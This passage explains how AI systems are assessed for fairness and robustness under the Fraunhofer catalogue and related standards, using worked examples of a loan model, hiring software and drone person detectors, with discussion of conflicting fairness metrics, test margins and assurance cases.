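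If $PPV$ and $FNR$ are the same in both groups, the last two factors are the same. The first factor is 4 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, so $FPR$ must differ. For a model that approves any good risks, the only exception is if it never approves a bad one, which makes $FPR$ zero in both groups.

Suppose the bank requires predictive parity, so that 92.3 per cent of approved applicants in the second group repay, as in the first. If the model still approves 90 per cent of that group's good risks, it can approve only 11.25 per cent of the bad ones, or 45 people instead of 120. It would then fail equalised odds, because it would still approve 30 per cent of the bad risks in the first group. The second group's approval rate would fall to 58.5 per cent and the approval ratio to 0.75, so the model would also fail the four-fifths rule.

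Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that give each person a probability. The first of their three conditions is calibration, which requires, for example, that in each group 70 per cent of applicants with a score of 70 per cent repay. The other two, called balance conditions, require that applicants who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that applicants who would not repay also have the same average score in both groups.

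The loan example shows why the three conditions conflict. Let $s_1$ be the average score of people who would repay and $s_0$ the average score of the others. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

$$p s_1 + (1-p) s_0 = p$$

Rearranged, this gives $s_0 = 4(1-s_1)$ for the first group and $s_0 = 1.5(1-s_1)$ for the second. If both groups have the same $s_1$ and $s_0$, both equations hold only when $s_1$ is 1 and $s_0$ is 0, which would require the model to predict perfectly who will repay. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can hold only with perfect prediction or equal base rates.

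The hiring software that invites exactly the 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women predicts perfectly. It meets equalised odds and predictive parity but fails demographic parity, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether it is fair.

Small tolerances don't remove the conflict either. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a model can approximately meet their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. In the loan example, if 72 per cent of the second group repaid instead of 60, the same model would approve 73.2 per cent of that group, and 88.5 per cent of those approved would repay. Every gap would then be below five points. With the original groups, the developer would have to raise the limit to at least 12 points for the model to pass all three tests, and would have to justify doing so.

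Both papers respond to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which makes the program, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides' figures were correct. The reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white, so any high-risk threshold that met predictive parity had to produce unequal error rates.

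Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any of the fairness definitions. They note that the result applies equally to human decision-makers, so replacing the software with people would not help.

### Who chooses the definition

Each definition protects people from a different harm. Under equalised odds, applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Predictive parity matters to borrowers as well as the bank, because a loan that someone can't repay may do them lasting damage. In the example, 18.2 per cent of approved borrowers in the second group default, against 7.7 per cent in the first. Demographic parity appeals to people who think the difference in repayment is itself unjust, perhaps because one group has been underpaid for decades, whereas the other two definitions take that difference as given.

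The choice of metric also depends on what the system is used for. Chouldechova considers demographic parity, which she calls statistical parity, well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Grazioso and colleagues note that if a disease is more common in one sex, doctors don't want a program that diagnoses it equally often in both. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) says that the conflict between metrics can force stakeholders to make difficult choices. A statistician can tell them what they would give up with each choice, but has no special authority to decide for them.

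The law only partly settles what counts as fair. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating a person less favourably on a protected ground such as ethnic origin, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

If the two groups in the loan example differed in ethnic origin, a rejected applicant might cite the 12-point gap as evidence of indirect discrimination. According to Grazioso and colleagues, such a disparity may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the bank. The bank would then have to show that its model serves a legitimate aim, such as avoiding defaults, and that a less harmful method would not achieve it. None of the metrics in the table can show whether the model meets these conditions. *Co-designing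 for Compliance* (2026), which deals with hiring software, stresses that a court may find discrimination in a system that passes a fairness metric and may accept a disadvantage that is well justified. It still describes metrics as useful for spotting risks.

Regulators mostly do not specify which fairness metric to use. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act requires bias detection without naming a metric and that Colorado requires reasonable care without defining it. New York City requires audits to measure demographic parity, but a system may pass and still discriminate in other ways. The paper adds that if one supplier optimises the CV reader for equal selection rates and another optimises the ranking for equal error rates, the combined system may meet neither standard. It recommends that auditors, employers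 and suppliers record which metric each component uses.

Developers can abuse the freedom to choose a metric. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes "fairness hacking", in which developers pick whichever metric makes their system look fair. The developer of the loan model could report a gap of zero under equalised odds and omit the other two results.

The catalogue requires a written justification, which makes this harder. The developer must also document how to deal with conflicting definitions. For the loan model, a good record would name equalised odds as the criterion, give the results for all three definitions, and explain why the bank accepts a 12-point gap in approval rates. The catalogue does not expressly require results for the rejected definitions, but an assessor should ask for them because they help show which applicants the developer's choice disadvantages.

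A developer could also set two limits for the same metric. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* proposes hard constraints, which stop the process until someone corrects the problem, and soft constraints, which only create a record. With a soft limit of five points and a hard limit of 15, the loan model could go into use, but the record would show that its approval gap exceeded the soft limit. Both limits would still need a justification.

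### Checking and correcting the training data

The AI Act regulates the inputs of high-risk systems more than their outputs. According to Meding, its main rule on bias is Article 10, which requires providers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act regulates biased outputs directly only where a system keeps learning and its outputs could influence its later inputs. Meding concludes that the usual fairness metrics, which were designed for outputs, do not directly apply to Article 10, and that general anti-discrimination law may still cover the outputs.

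Under the catalogue's criterion FN-R-FN-CR-02, the developer chooses metrics and target intervals for bias in the training data, or explains why it needs no closer examination. A bank might measure each group's share of the records and the difference in recorded repayment between groups, which is 20 points in the example. How to handle this difference depends on what the records contain. If they show who actually repaid, the difference is real information about credit risk, but the model may learn loan officers' prejudices if the records show whom the officers trusted.

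One method the catalogue suggests for correcting data is reweighing, which gives some records more influence on training than others. In the standard version, a record's weight is the share of records with the same group and repayment outcome that would be expected if repayment were unrelated to group, divided by their actual share. In the loan example, half the applicants belong to each group and 70 per cent of all applicants repay, so members of the second group who repaid would be expected to make up 35 per cent of all records. They actually make up 30 per cent, so each of their records gets a weight of 35/30, or about 1.17.

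| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, repaid | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |
| First group, did not repay | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Second group, repaid | 600 | 1.17 | 700 |
| Second group, did not repay | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |

Reweighing makes both groups seem to repay at the same rate, which pushes the model towards demographic parity. This may not help a developer who has chosen equalised odds, and it could even make the errors less equal. FN-R-FN-ME-02 therefore requires the developer to explain why a correction is effective for the chosen fairness metric.

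The developer can also change the training method, for example by adding a penalty for unfair results, or adjust the outputs afterwards. A simple adjustment would be to approve applicants from the second group at a lower score. This could close the gap in approval rates, but it treats people differently because of their group, so the bank would risk direct discrimination under EU law. The developer needs legal advice before choosing such a measure, even if it brings the metric into the target interval.

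Calculating any of these metrics requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, but data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnic origin. Meding explains that Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus has since extended the legal basis for some processing of this kind, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

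The remaining fairness measures are mostly tests. The developer tests the AI component on data that was not used in training, then tests the whole application, including any rules that programmers have added around the model. Under FN-R-FN-ME-08, the operator also monitors the outputs once the application is in use. A bank can calculate demographic parity and predictive parity from its own records, which show whom it approved and which of those borrowers repaid. Equalised odds also depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which the bank can't observe because it didn't lend to them. To monitor equalised odds, the one definition that its model meets, the bank would need to estimate that number, perhaps from rejected applicants' later credit records or by lending to a small random sample of them.

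## Robustness broken down into tests and limits

A loan model can meet its fairness limits on clean test data and still reject a good applicant because someone left a zero off her income. The Fraunhofer catalogue covers typing errors, sensor noise, blurred pictures and similar disturbances under robustness, a risk area of the reliability dimension. A requirement to "be robust" is as vague as one to "be fair", and a system that is robust in one setting may fail in another. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a developer has to specify what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes in the input it should withstand ("robustness to what").

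Software that searches drone pictures for missing people, for example, might use a classifier to decide whether a picture shows a person. Rescue teams would use the software in rain, in smoke and at dusk, so they would learn little from tests on pictures taken on sunny afternoons.

### Robustness and its neighbours

The reliability dimension has separate risk areas for several problems that people often call a lack of robustness:

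| Risk area | Example input | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in standard cases | A hiker in a clearing on a bright day | Find the hiker |
| Robustness | The same clearing in rain | Still find the hiker |
| Intercepting errors at model level | The same clearing on a moonless night | Detect that it cannot judge the picture, and alert the operator |
| Uncertainty estimation | Any of these pictures | Give a confidence that matches how often it is right |

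For the standard cases, the developer describes the application domain, which is the inputs that the software will receive in operation and should process correctly. A program can perform well on ordinary inputs for the wrong reason. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a program that recognised ships mainly by the wave pattern on the water. Its developers therefore retrained it on pictures with more varied waves.

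Robustness tests use inputs near the edge of the application domain, where a correct answer is still possible. The developer also needs a way to detect inputs outside the domain, such as the photograph of a knee given to the cataract program.

Confidence scores can help with this detection only if they are calibrated, like the loan scores. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that neural networks often report high confidence even when badly wrong, so a developer has to test and often correct the scores before anyone relies on them.

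### Drawing the boundary

Under RE-R-RO-RI-01, the developer lists the expected disturbances and estimates how often each will occur, how strong it will be and what damage a wrong output could do. The catalogue's examples include sensor noise, delayed data, objects out of position and changes in the weather. The developer then defines the application boundary, the maximum strength of disturbance at which the software should still work.

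Three criteria turn this analysis into something testable:

| Criterion | What the developer specifies | Possible entry for the drone software |
|---|---|---|
| RE-R-RO-CR-01 | The application boundary, in numbers where possible | Light down to one eighth of normal daylight |
| RE-R-RO-CR-02 | A metric, and a target interval for each type of disturbance | At least 80% accuracy in low light |
| RE-R-RO-CR-03 | How fully the test data cover the boundary | Test pictures at every light level and over every type of terrain |

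Measuring the strength of a disturbance can be difficult. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three person detectors on two sets of drone pictures with nine simulated disturbances, each at three strengths. Darkness could be expressed in physical units, as a loss of 1.6, 2.9 or 4.5 photographic stops, where each stop halves the light. Contrast was a poorer guide. At full strength, the simulated smoke and dust left almost the same contrast in the pictures, but one detector found 39 per cent of the people in one condition and 6 per cent in the other. A developer who set the same contrast limit for both would treat two very different risks as equal.

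The developer can also respond to a bad result by moving the boundary. If the drone software fails in low light, the developer can declare low light outside the application domain, and the robustness criterion no longer applies. The catalogue then requires an analysis of whether such pictures pose an unacceptable risk. If they do, the developer needs a way to detect them and a planned response, such as handing the search back to a human observer. This is reasonable for a team that searches only by day, but an assessor should object if the supplier advertises the software for night searches.

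### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Rain and sensor noise disturb an image in ways that don't depend on the model. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a large error, and an attacker can calculate such a change.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +1 or −1, adds up the results and reports a person if the total is positive. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by one unit mostly cancels out, and typically changes the total by about

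$$\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$$

An attacker who knows the weights can lower the total by 10,000 by moving every pixel in the direction that reduces it. This has 100 times the effect of random noise, although neither moves any pixel by more than one unit. A model could therefore pass a test with random noise and fail against an attack that is just as hard to see.

Random disturbances and attacks need different criteria. For random disturbances, the tester draws a sample of disturbed pictures and counts the correct answers. For attacks, the tester sets the largest permitted change, runs an attack program that searches within that limit for a change that causes a wrong answer, and counts the pictures for which it finds one. ISO (2025) describes this measure in a draft standard on testing neural networks. A low success rate shows only that the chosen attacks mostly failed, and a better attack might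 succeed.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier with six attack methods, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on American X-rays to see whether it worked for a different population. Both groups measured how well the classifier separated sick from healthy patients before and after the attacks or the change of population, but neither test could have replaced the other.

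The risk analysis determines how much effort should go into dealing with attacks. Poretschkin and colleagues consider attacks especially relevant where the public has access to the system, as with a free online service or a surveillance camera. The developer of a rescue drone could justify focusing more on rain and darkness, because few missing people would try to avoid being detected. Testing with adversarial examples can still be useful, because they reveal weaknesses that may also cause errors when nobody is attacking.

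The AI Act divides the subject differently. Article 15 covers errors and faults in its fourth paragraph and adversarial examples in its fifth, which deals with cybersecurity (reproduced in the robustness guide of the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, 2025). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also drafting a separate cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026). A supplier who has documented both kinds of test under the catalogue's robustness heading may have to present them separately to show compliance with the Act.

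### A good average with one bad result

Suppose the developer tests the drone classifier on 200 pictures for each of five disturbances:

| Disturbance | Accuracy | Margin of error, in points | Floor of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 96% | ±2.7 | Pass |
| Sensor noise | 94% | ±3.3 | Pass |
| Motion blur | 93% | ±3.5 | Pass |
| Haze | 91% | ±4.0 | Pass |
| Low light | 71% | ±6.3 | Fail |

The mean is 89 per cent, which meets a limit of 85 per cent. The worst result is 71 per cent, which is below a floor of 80 per cent. If the developer had set a limit only for the mean, the classifier would pass even if its accuracy in low light fell to 51 per cent, close to what random guessing would achieve if half the pictures contained people.

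The mean also depends on which disturbances the developer chooses to test. Adding a sixth, easy disturbance with 96 per cent accuracy would raise the mean to 90 per cent without improving the software. The mean also gives each disturbance the same weight, regardless of how often it occurs. If half of all searches took place in low light and the other four conditions shared the rest equally, the expected accuracy would be about 82 per cent, which is below the limit.

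Real detectors can be even more uneven. On one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's two sets of pictures, simulated rain cut the three detectors' recall (the share of people present that a detector finds) by at most 11 per cent. At the strongest simulated loss of light, equivalent to a dim dusk, all three found nobody in either set. Simulations can exaggerate such losses, but detection was almost as poor on 300 real night pictures, at 2 people out of 759.

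For this reason, a worst-case minimum is the better safeguard when a single failure can kill someone. The catalogue is consistent with this approach, since it requires a target interval for each type of disturbance. The intervals may differ, so a developer could accept 75 per cent in rare conditions and require 90 per cent in common ones, with a justification for each. A mean is still useful for choosing between two classifiers that both meet their minimums.

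Whether a classifier meets a floor depends on how strong the test disturbances are, because any classifier will fail if the disturbance is strong enough. A supplier who tests only in light drizzle can report a better worst case than one who tests in a storm. Results with the same floor are comparable only if the suppliers used the same disturbances at the same strengths.

As with the signature checker, a metric that counts all errors equally can hide the harm. Suppose 100 of the 200 low-light pictures show a person, and all 58 errors are missed people. Accuracy is still 71 per cent, but recall, the share of pictures showing a person that the software detects, is only 42 per cent. Recall matters more to a search team, which can easily dismiss a false alarm.

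Most detectors give each possible person a score and report only those who score above a threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose each detector's threshold on clean pictures and kept it for all the disturbances, because a rescue team cannot readjust it for every change in the weather. A supplier who picked the best threshold for each disturbance would report results that no user could achieve.

### How many pictures are enough

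A test result is an estimate, since another 200 pictures would give a slightly different one. If $p$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of independent test pictures, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 95 per cent on 200 pictures, this gives a margin of about 3 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 92 to 98 per cent. The result would not show that the classifier meets a limit of 93 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

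In the drone test, the system clearly fails in low light, because even the top of the range for its accuracy, about 77 per cent, is below the 80 per cent floor. A measured accuracy of 82 per cent would be harder to interpret, because the margin of error on 200 pictures is more than 5 points and the true figure could be below 80. The developer would need about 1,400 pictures to reduce the margin to 2 points.

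A good classifier can also fail because the samples are small. If its true accuracy were 82 per cent under all five disturbances, tests on 200 pictures each would produce at least one result below 80 per cent about two times in three. The developer should therefore decide in advance how to treat borderline results. A cautious rule is to pass the classifier only if the whole range lies above the floor, which gives the developer a reason to collect more data.

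The catalogue's robustness criteria do not require a margin of error or a minimum sample size. But the developer has to show that the test data are suitable, and an assessor can use this requirement to ask for both.

The formula assumes that the pictures are independent. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so 200 frames from one flight may contain little more information than a handful of separate pictures. Vinaykumar and Kamasani kept related frames together when they split their pictures into training and test data, so that a detector could not score well by having seen nearly the same picture before. The margin also leaves out any error from testing in the wrong places. Ten thousand pictures of moorland would give a very precise result that might not hold in a forest.

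### From training to live operation

The catalogue's robustness measures cover the data, the training, the tests and the monitoring once the system is in use. The developer can add altered images to the training data, but then has to show that the test still contains enough variety. Poretschkin and colleagues mention image recognition that learns to handle images rotated by 90 degrees but still fails at 45. A test with only 90-degree rotations would miss this failure.

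Vinaykumar and Kamasani found a similar limit when they retrained their detectors on milder darkness. Recall at the strongest level, which they had left out of the training, rose from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent. The retraining made some other results worse, by amounts that varied between detectors, and it did not help with real night pictures. A developer who tested only with simulated darkness would therefore have reported an improvement that would not have helped rescuers working at night.

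The catalogue therefore also requires tests under real conditions. The developer must also search for rare but difficult inputs, such as a ball rolling into the road from behind a parked car.

While the system is running, the operator checks where possible that inputs are of sufficient quality and that outputs are plausible. If software estimates a pedestrian's speed at 35 km/h, for example, a second unit should check the result. Plausibility checks are less useful for a search drone, because its software gives the same output when it overlooks somebody as when nobody is there. An operator could test for this by placing volunteers in the search area during practice flights.

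### Provisions instead of scores in VDE SPEC 90012

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (VDE SPEC 90012; Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) instead covers robustness with questions that are mostly about the provisions a developer has made. An assessor answers each question with a level from A (best) to G.

Question R1.4 is whether the system is robust against changing environments and unusual inputs. For level A, the system must track changes in its environment and have mechanisms to adapt to them. Level B requires only a reasonable degree of adaptation, and level C applies if the system copes in only part of its domain. No level specifies a required accuracy or a maximum permitted drop in accuracy.

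Question R2.1 covers changes after launch. The grade is an A for continuous monitoring and testing across the whole operational domain, a C for regular monitoring of the most important areas, and an F for occasional testing. By monitoring and testing continuously across the whole domain, the drone developer could get an A with a classifier that is right only 71 per cent of the time in low light.

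Another question, R1.3, does concern testing before launch, but its level depends on what the developer tested and documented, not on the score. Hauschke and Hildebrandt distinguish the conditions a developer designs a system for from those the system can reasonably be expected to meet. Level A requires live tests that cover foreseeable situations of both kinds, which is an advantage over the Fraunhofer criteria. A developer who designed the drone software for daylight would also have to test it at dusk, because searches often run late.

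Good monitoring matters because no developer can test every situation in advance. But a rescue team that wants to know how many people the software will miss at dusk needs the test results as well as the letter grades.

### What the ISO methods let an assessor conclude

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, gives an overview of existing methods (ISO, 2021). Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical analysis and can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion (ISO, 2023).

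A proof might show that changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels cannot alter the classifier's answer for a particular picture. This is stronger than any number of successful tests, but AESIA points out that such a local guarantee does not extend to other pictures. A global guarantee would cover every permitted input, but it is harder to formulate because someone has to define which inputs are permitted.

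Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO circulated the draft in December 2025, and ISO still lists it as under development, although voting on the draft has closed. The methods in it support different conclusions:

| Method | What the assessor measures | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference between normal and disturbed conditions | The system is robust in this respect if the drop is below the limit |
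| Direct test | The share of test cases with an unacceptable response to the disturbance | The system is robust in this respect if the share is below the limit |
| Reliability estimate | The estimated probability of a failure | The system is robust in this respect if the probability is below the limit, but this is not a proof |
| Separability or curvature | Mathematical properties of the data or the model's outputs | One model is more robust than another |

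In the first three methods, the assessor needs a limit before the assessment begins. The draft also requires testing each disturbance separately where possible, and testing meaningful combinations. Five disturbances at three strengths each would produce 90 pairs, so the developer has to decide which ones matter, such as rain at dusk. If a developer moves the network to different hardware, such as a small chip on the drone, the draft recommends checking whether the lower numerical precision has made the network less robust.

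A poor system can also have a small drop in accuracy. Suppose the drone classifier is 97 per cent accurate on clean pictures and 71 per cent accurate in low light, while a rival scores 72 and 70. The rival drops only 2 points, compared with 26, but is less accurate in both conditions. Some direct tests have a similar weakness. A classifier that answers "no person" to every picture would pass any test based only on whether its answers change. An assessor should read these results together with the accuracy under each condition.

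AESIA's guide is less strict about the order of work. Its six steps run from setting objectives and metrics, through planning and carrying out experiments, to analysing the results, interpreting them and deciding. If a system falls short, the provider may improve it or change the objectives, metrics or experiments, then repeat the process until the system reaches the goal. This is normal in development, but for the final assessment the provider should fix the limits and use new test data, because a system that passes on the tenth attempt with the same pictures may have been tuned to them.

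None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In its December 2025 guide, AESIA expected one European standard to cover both accuracy and robustness, but according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a separate project on robustness began on 4 August 2026. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards will be specific enough, and propose adding field-specific standards that identify the relevant disturbances and suitable tests. For search drones, such a standard could prescribe a test at dusk and set the minimum share of people the software must find.

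## From evidence to a conclusion: the bottom-up phase

Even if a standard told the drone developer to test at dusk, someone would still have to decide what to conclude from the result. In the Fraunhofer catalogue, this happens in the bottom-up phase. The developer records the measures for each risk area, with evidence for each measure. The developer or an outside assessor then uses this evidence to argue for a conclusion about each risk area, and uses those conclusions to argue for one about the dimension. Poretschkin and colleagues call this reasoning a "safeguarding argumentation". The last step is to reach a verdict on the application across all the dimensions.

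The hiring software is a good example because it has a fault that only some of the tests can find. Its fairness criterion is that the invitation rates of qualified men and qualified women differ by no more than five percentage points.

### Measures in four places

The catalogue sorts measures by where they take effect. For the fairness risk area, the hiring software's supplier might make these entries:

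| Place | Measures in the catalogue | Possible entry for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ME-01 and ME-02 | Count the women in the training data and give their records more weight |
| AI component | ME-03 to ME-05 | Penalise unequal invitation rates during training, then test the ranking on new applicants |
| Embedding | ME-06 and ME-07 | Examine the rule that discards CVs with long gaps, then test the whole application |
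| Operation | ME-08 | Compare invitation rates every month |

The places can overlap because the AI component and the embedding are parts of the application, while data and operation are stages in its lifecycle. For example, CVs that arrive during operation may become training data for the next version.

Sorting measures in this way helps an assessor see where a risk remains unaddressed. For example, even careful balancing of the training data will not affect a rule that a programmer added to the embedding. Not every category needs measures for every risk, though. For changes in fairness after launch, the catalogue lists measures only for data and operation.

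### Three kinds of evidence

Each measure has a code that shows which evidence it requires: documentation (Do), a test report (Te), a process description (Pr) or a combination of these. Monitoring the outputs in operation, for example, requires all three.

Documentation has to make the effect of a measure clear to a competent outsider. A supplier that chose a particular training method must explain how that method makes the rankings fairer. A test report must describe the test data and procedure as well as the results. For a process, the supplier sets out the planned steps in detail, even if the application is not yet in use. A useful description of fairness monitoring would state who compares which rates, how often, and what that person does when the gap is too large, instead of only promising to monitor fairness regularly.

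A test report deserves more trust than a process description because it shows what the software did under particular conditions, rather than what somebody intends to do. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, an assessment offers a higher level of assurance when the assessor runs independent tests instead of relying on the developer's reports.

### Enough measures, but not all of them

A developer does not have to take every measure in the catalogue. Poretschkin and colleagues think doing so is usually neither feasible nor proportionate, and require only that the chosen measures together reduce the relevant risks to an acceptable level. The developer can add measures that the catalogue does not list, such as ordinary IT security. The developer must give a reason for some omissions, including not correcting the training data.

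*Safety in AI systems*, an article from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, supports this flexibility. It recommends that regulation focus on the main safety claims, because a detailed requirement may be irrelevant to a particular system's safety argument and may cause needless expense. If the hiring software's only fault is the rule about CV gaps, a requirement to rebalance the training data would cost money without helping anyone.

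The drawback is that somebody must judge whether the measures are sufficient together, and a long list can look more convincing than it is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots and similar systems, warns against combining evidence without considering whether the pieces depend on each other. Suppose two fairness tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a certain fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is one in a hundred. But if both use the same set of applicants, with hardly any parents returning to work, the second test will probably miss whatever the first one did. The chance that both miss the fault then stays close to one in ten, even though the supplier has two reports.

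### Following a missed target upwards

Suppose the supplier tests the hiring software three times, each time with 5,000 qualified men and 5,000 qualified women:

| Test | Men invited | Women invited | Gap in points | Limit of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI component alone | 83% | 80% | 3 | Met |
| Whole application | 82% | 73% | 9 | Missed |
| Whole application after a change, with new applicants | 82% | 75% | 7 | Missed |

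The margin of error on each gap is about 1.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the misses. The AI component passes, but the embedding discards every CV with an employment break of more than a year, which affects more women than men. After the second test, the supplier keeps the rule because some customers like it, but raises the limit to two years. The application still misses its target.

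The supplier has to record this deviation in the overall assessment of the risk area, under the code FN-R-FN-OA. The same applies to a criterion that the application meets only partly or only some of the time. The overall assessment also includes a judgement of how far the measures for operation fulfil the criteria without a number.

An application that deviates from a target interval does not automatically fail the assessment. This is sensible, because automatic failure would give suppliers another reason to set lenient limits. But it also makes target intervals less strict than they look, and much depends on how the assessor treats the deviation at the next level.

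That level is the summary of the dimension, coded FN-S. It collects the residual risks from both fairness risk areas and rates them together as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. Whoever gives the rating must take the protection requirement into account and explain the result.

The catalogue has no formula for turning a seven-point gap into one of these ratings. In the test, the gap means that 350 qualified women missed an invitation they would have received at the men's rate, 100 more than the limit allows. Fairness has a high protection requirement here, so this is hard to call negligible. The test of the AI component also suggests that the gap would fall to about three points if the supplier removed the rule. Most of the harm is therefore easy to avoid, and "unacceptable" seems the right rating.

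The same numbers could lead to a different rating in another application. Suppose a program that suggests names for people in social media photos recognises 82 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women. Its protection requirement is medium, and users can type in a name when the program misses someone. An assessor might reasonably rate the gap as non-negligible but acceptable, although it would still annoy people.

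The rating covers all the residual risks together, so problems that are tolerable separately can be intolerable in combination. For example, if the supplier has also failed to decide how often to check the invitation rates after launch, the gap could grow for a year before anybody noticed. The summary must also mention possible side effects on other dimensions, such as a less accurate ranking caused by the penalty for unequal rates. The summary ends with a conclusion about fairness alone.

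### Going back after a failed test

All these judgements are based on the criteria from the top-down phase. When a test fails, the developer often goes back to the measures, and the catalogue provides for this in several places. Under FN-R-FN-ME-06, for instance, the developer explains how the embedding deals with weaknesses found when testing the AI component.

Sometimes the risk analysis itself was incomplete. Suppose the supplier reads the discarded CVs and finds that many belong to people who were off work with a long illness. Nobody had considered that the software might disadvantage this group. Besides changing the rule, the supplier would have to add the group to the risk analysis, set a criterion for it and test again. The catalogue also requires a process for improving the application when somebody identifies a new type of discrimination after launch. The developer must show that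 the improvement does not put other people at a disadvantage.

A fairness test can uncover a problem in another dimension. In *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) examined whether FinBERT, a language model that rates financial news as positive, neutral or negative, treated news from poorer countries unfairly. In one text, car registrations had fallen by 97 per cent, but the model rated the news as positive with 100 per cent confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" did not change the rating, but removing a sentence about 1.68 million new cars changed it to negative. The researchers concluded that the model had a reliability problem, probably not a fairness problem, and entered it in the risk register for other teams. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, such a finding would belong in the reliability dimension,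 and a developer who had looked only at the fairness result might never have recorded it there.

### Criteria written after the results

Poretschkin and colleagues require the developer to translate the fairness goal into quantitative criteria before measuring, so that the later check can be objective. A supplier who measures first can set the limit above the measured gap.

Choosing the criterion after seeing the results makes a pass much weaker evidence, as well as allowing a lenient limit. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judge evidence by whether it would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. Their main text gives no such probabilities because any figures would be highly subjective, but invented ones can illustrate the point.

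Suppose fair software has a 95 per cent chance of passing a criterion fixed in advance, and unfair software a 10 per cent chance. A pass is then 9.5 times as likely with fair software. Now suppose that the supplier calculates $k$ different fairness metrics, looks at the results and reports one that passes. If unfair software has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each of them, the chance that it passes at least one is

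$$1 - 0.9^k$$

With five metrics, the chance that unfair software passes at least one is 41 per cent. With 19, the number of fairness definitions in the catalogue's appendix, it is 86 per cent. Fair software would almost certainly pass at least one of the 19 too. A pass is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with fair software as with unfair software, which gives an assessor almost no evidence that the software is fair.

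In reality many of the definitions overlap, so the chance of finding one that passes would rise more slowly. But a supplier can also choose the groups, the test data and the limit after seeing the results, which gives it many more combinations to try. A written justification offers limited protection, because an assessor who sees only the final document can't tell how many other criteria the supplier tried. Obtaining a dated copy of the criteria before the tests begin would help.

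A supplier sometimes has good reason to change a criterion. Adding people returning from a long illness to the groups it compares, for example, makes the assessment stricter. But raising the limit from five points to eight because the result was seven removes the chance of failure. In either case, the supplier should keep the old criterion and its result in the record, explain the change and test again with new applicants.

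### Assurance cases

Engineers in other fields have long written out this kind of argument as an **assurance case**, which states a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. Assurance cases are common in aerospace, railways, the car industry and healthcare, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing them automatically.

*Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Hauer, Adler and Zweig, 2021) proposed using them for fairness. Poretschkin and colleagues cite the paper as similar to their own fairness procedure. The paper's process begins before development, when a group that includes lawyers, ethicists and members of the affected groups collects situations that people might perceive as unfair. The group chooses metrics and thresholds that would detect these situations, and records any that no metric can detect. Developers turn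 the thresholds into tests, which they preferably automate so they can rerun them after every change to the software.

Hauer and colleagues point out that a result can depend on the mix of people in the test data. Suppose a program makes errors for 5 per cent of a majority group and 25 per cent of a minority group. The overall error rate is 7 per cent if the minority makes up a tenth of the test data, but 15 per cent if it makes up half. Hauer and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may need two thresholds, one for a realistic mix and one for a balanced mix.

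The assurance case then argues that software which passes the tests is "fair enough" for its purpose. For the hiring software, part of it might look like this:

| Part | Possible entry for the hiring software |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The software is fair enough to preselect applicants for office jobs at this company |
| Context | Recruiters see the ranking and make the final decision |
| Sub-claim | Qualified men and qualified women have invitation rates within five points of each other |
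| Argument | Applicants who meet the job requirements should have the same chance of an invitation |
| Assumption | The people who decided which test applicants were qualified did so without prejudice |
| Evidence | The report on the test of the whole application |

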